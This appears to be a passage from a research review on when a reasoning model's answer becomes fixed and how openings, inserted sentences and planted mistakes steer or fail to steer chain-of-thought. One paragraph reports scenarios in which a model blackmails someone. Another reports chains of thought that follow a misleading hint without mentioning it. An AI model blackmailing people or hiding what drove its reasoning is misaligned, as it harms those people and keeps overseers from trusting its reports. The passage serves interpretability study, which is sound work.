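Even the early case comes late compared with Prefix Steering, which ends about 30 tokens before the actress's name. The words in between, "First, we need to identify the American actress", fit either actress equally well. A short edit could influence the choice of actress only through the cache or by changing how the model begins.

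The share of answers with at least one abrupt change varied widely between tasks, each represented by 30 questions:

| Task | Answers with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Maths word problems, two sets | 30% and 27% |
| Short stories | 7% |
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% |

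In stories without an abrupt change, the model mostly favoured one outcome from start to finish. The stories had to end with one of two supplied sentences, and the prompt had apparently determined the ending of most of them before the first word. Steering the opening of such a story means overturning a strong preference for one ending.

Random sampling can still disturb a stable answer. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of finishing an answer without sampling any token that would greatly change the outcome. For a question with two possible answers, raising the probability of one from 50% to about 92% would count as a large enough change. The chance of avoiding all such tokens averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Each one was fairly improbable, but there are many chances to sample one in a long answer.

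### A reversal and a slow build-up

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences in the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

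In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated that five base-16 digits, at four binary digits each, make 20. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model switched to converting the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model identified the conflict, checked both calculations, and found that the count of 20 included a leading zero.

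The opening led the model toward 20, but the model turned away from that result after a single sentence of planning, because the calculation that followed produced evidence that was not in the opening. An opening can make a wrong result more likely, but it cannot force later arithmetic to produce that result.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined how a bias survives once its source is gone. They gave a reasoning model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentences into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 continuations, and repeated this with more and more of the chain.

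This works like a clean re-reading with a hint in place of a steering vector. The copied sentences made the hinted answer more common, and the model did not immediately reject them. But the effect usually grew gradually over the whole chain, because the hint influenced many small decisions. One was how often the model reconsidered, as "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. Removing the hint after a few sentences would have prevented most of these influences.

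All the chains ended in the hinted answer, so its share had to be high by the end, but the experiment showed that the rise was mostly slow. For a concept that works like this hint, a short edit would lose much of the effect of constant steering.

Macar and colleagues also found that a sentence's effect depends on its source. In scenarios where a model might blackmail someone, inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern had little effect if a person or another model had written them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point reduced blackmail much more, and some kinds eliminated it. The effect of words written under steering may fall somewhere between these two cases.

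### Recovery from planted mistakes

Reasoning models often recover when someone disrupts their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems that all nine could solve. At five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through a correct chain of thought, they inserted material such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about another subject. They sampled eight continuations and counted a recovery if at least five were correct.

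Most models recovered from the insertions almost every time. Larger models did better, and early insertions did more harm than late ones. Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were central to recovery. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

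*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) supports the idea that expressed doubt helps a model change course. The tested models rarely lowered their stated confidence after a wrong step, but their continuations changed when the researchers inserted low confidence ratings at those points.

The tests of von Recum and colleagues make recovery more likely, because the model can already solve the problem and has some correct reasoning to return to. After a mistake in the first words, it has no such reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) placed unhelpful thoughts at the start and, according to von Recum and colleagues, showed that models struggle to recover. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first reasoning step affects the conclusion more than any other. So an opening has unusual influence, at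 least when it is as long as a whole reasoning step.

### Which answers an opening is likely to commit

How early an answer becomes fixed depends partly on how much work remains. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3-4B write a few lines before a yes-or-no verdict. At each token they computed the log odds of "yes" against "no" and looked for the point where the preference passed 88% and never changed sides afterward. This happened around token 6 on average, 31 tokens before the verdict, when the question was whether one sum exceeded another, and around token 26 when the question was whether a sum of four numbers was even.

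Forcing an immediate answer measures what the model would answer if it had to stop, whereas resampling measures what it would answer if it continued. These answers can differ. In the binary-digits problem, forcing an immediate answer did not reveal the importance of sentence 13. An early preference also does not necessarily control the final answer. Zhang and colleagues shifted the log odds by steering, but this did not reliably change the verdict that the model wrote.

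In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), classifiers could predict from the hidden states just before generation whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. Such a choice may be a good target for an edit at the final prompt token, although the model may still be able to reverse a decision that is predictable at that point.

An opening is most likely to determine the rest of an answer when its words already make the relevant choice and nothing in the prompt contradicts them. The clearest example is refusing a harmful request. Answering in Italian is another, once the opening contains several unmistakably Italian words. An opening has much less influence over a maths result, because later calculations bring in new evidence. Models can also reverse an opening that conflicts with the question, especially if they have learned to check their work.

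Politeness belongs to neither group, because a courteous first sentence gives the model no mistake to correct but leaves the tone of later sentences open. The resampling studies score a final answer or the ending of a story, so they do not show how quickly a tone fades. Measuring that would mean cutting polite answers off at successive sentences, having the model continue from each cut, and scoring only the new text.
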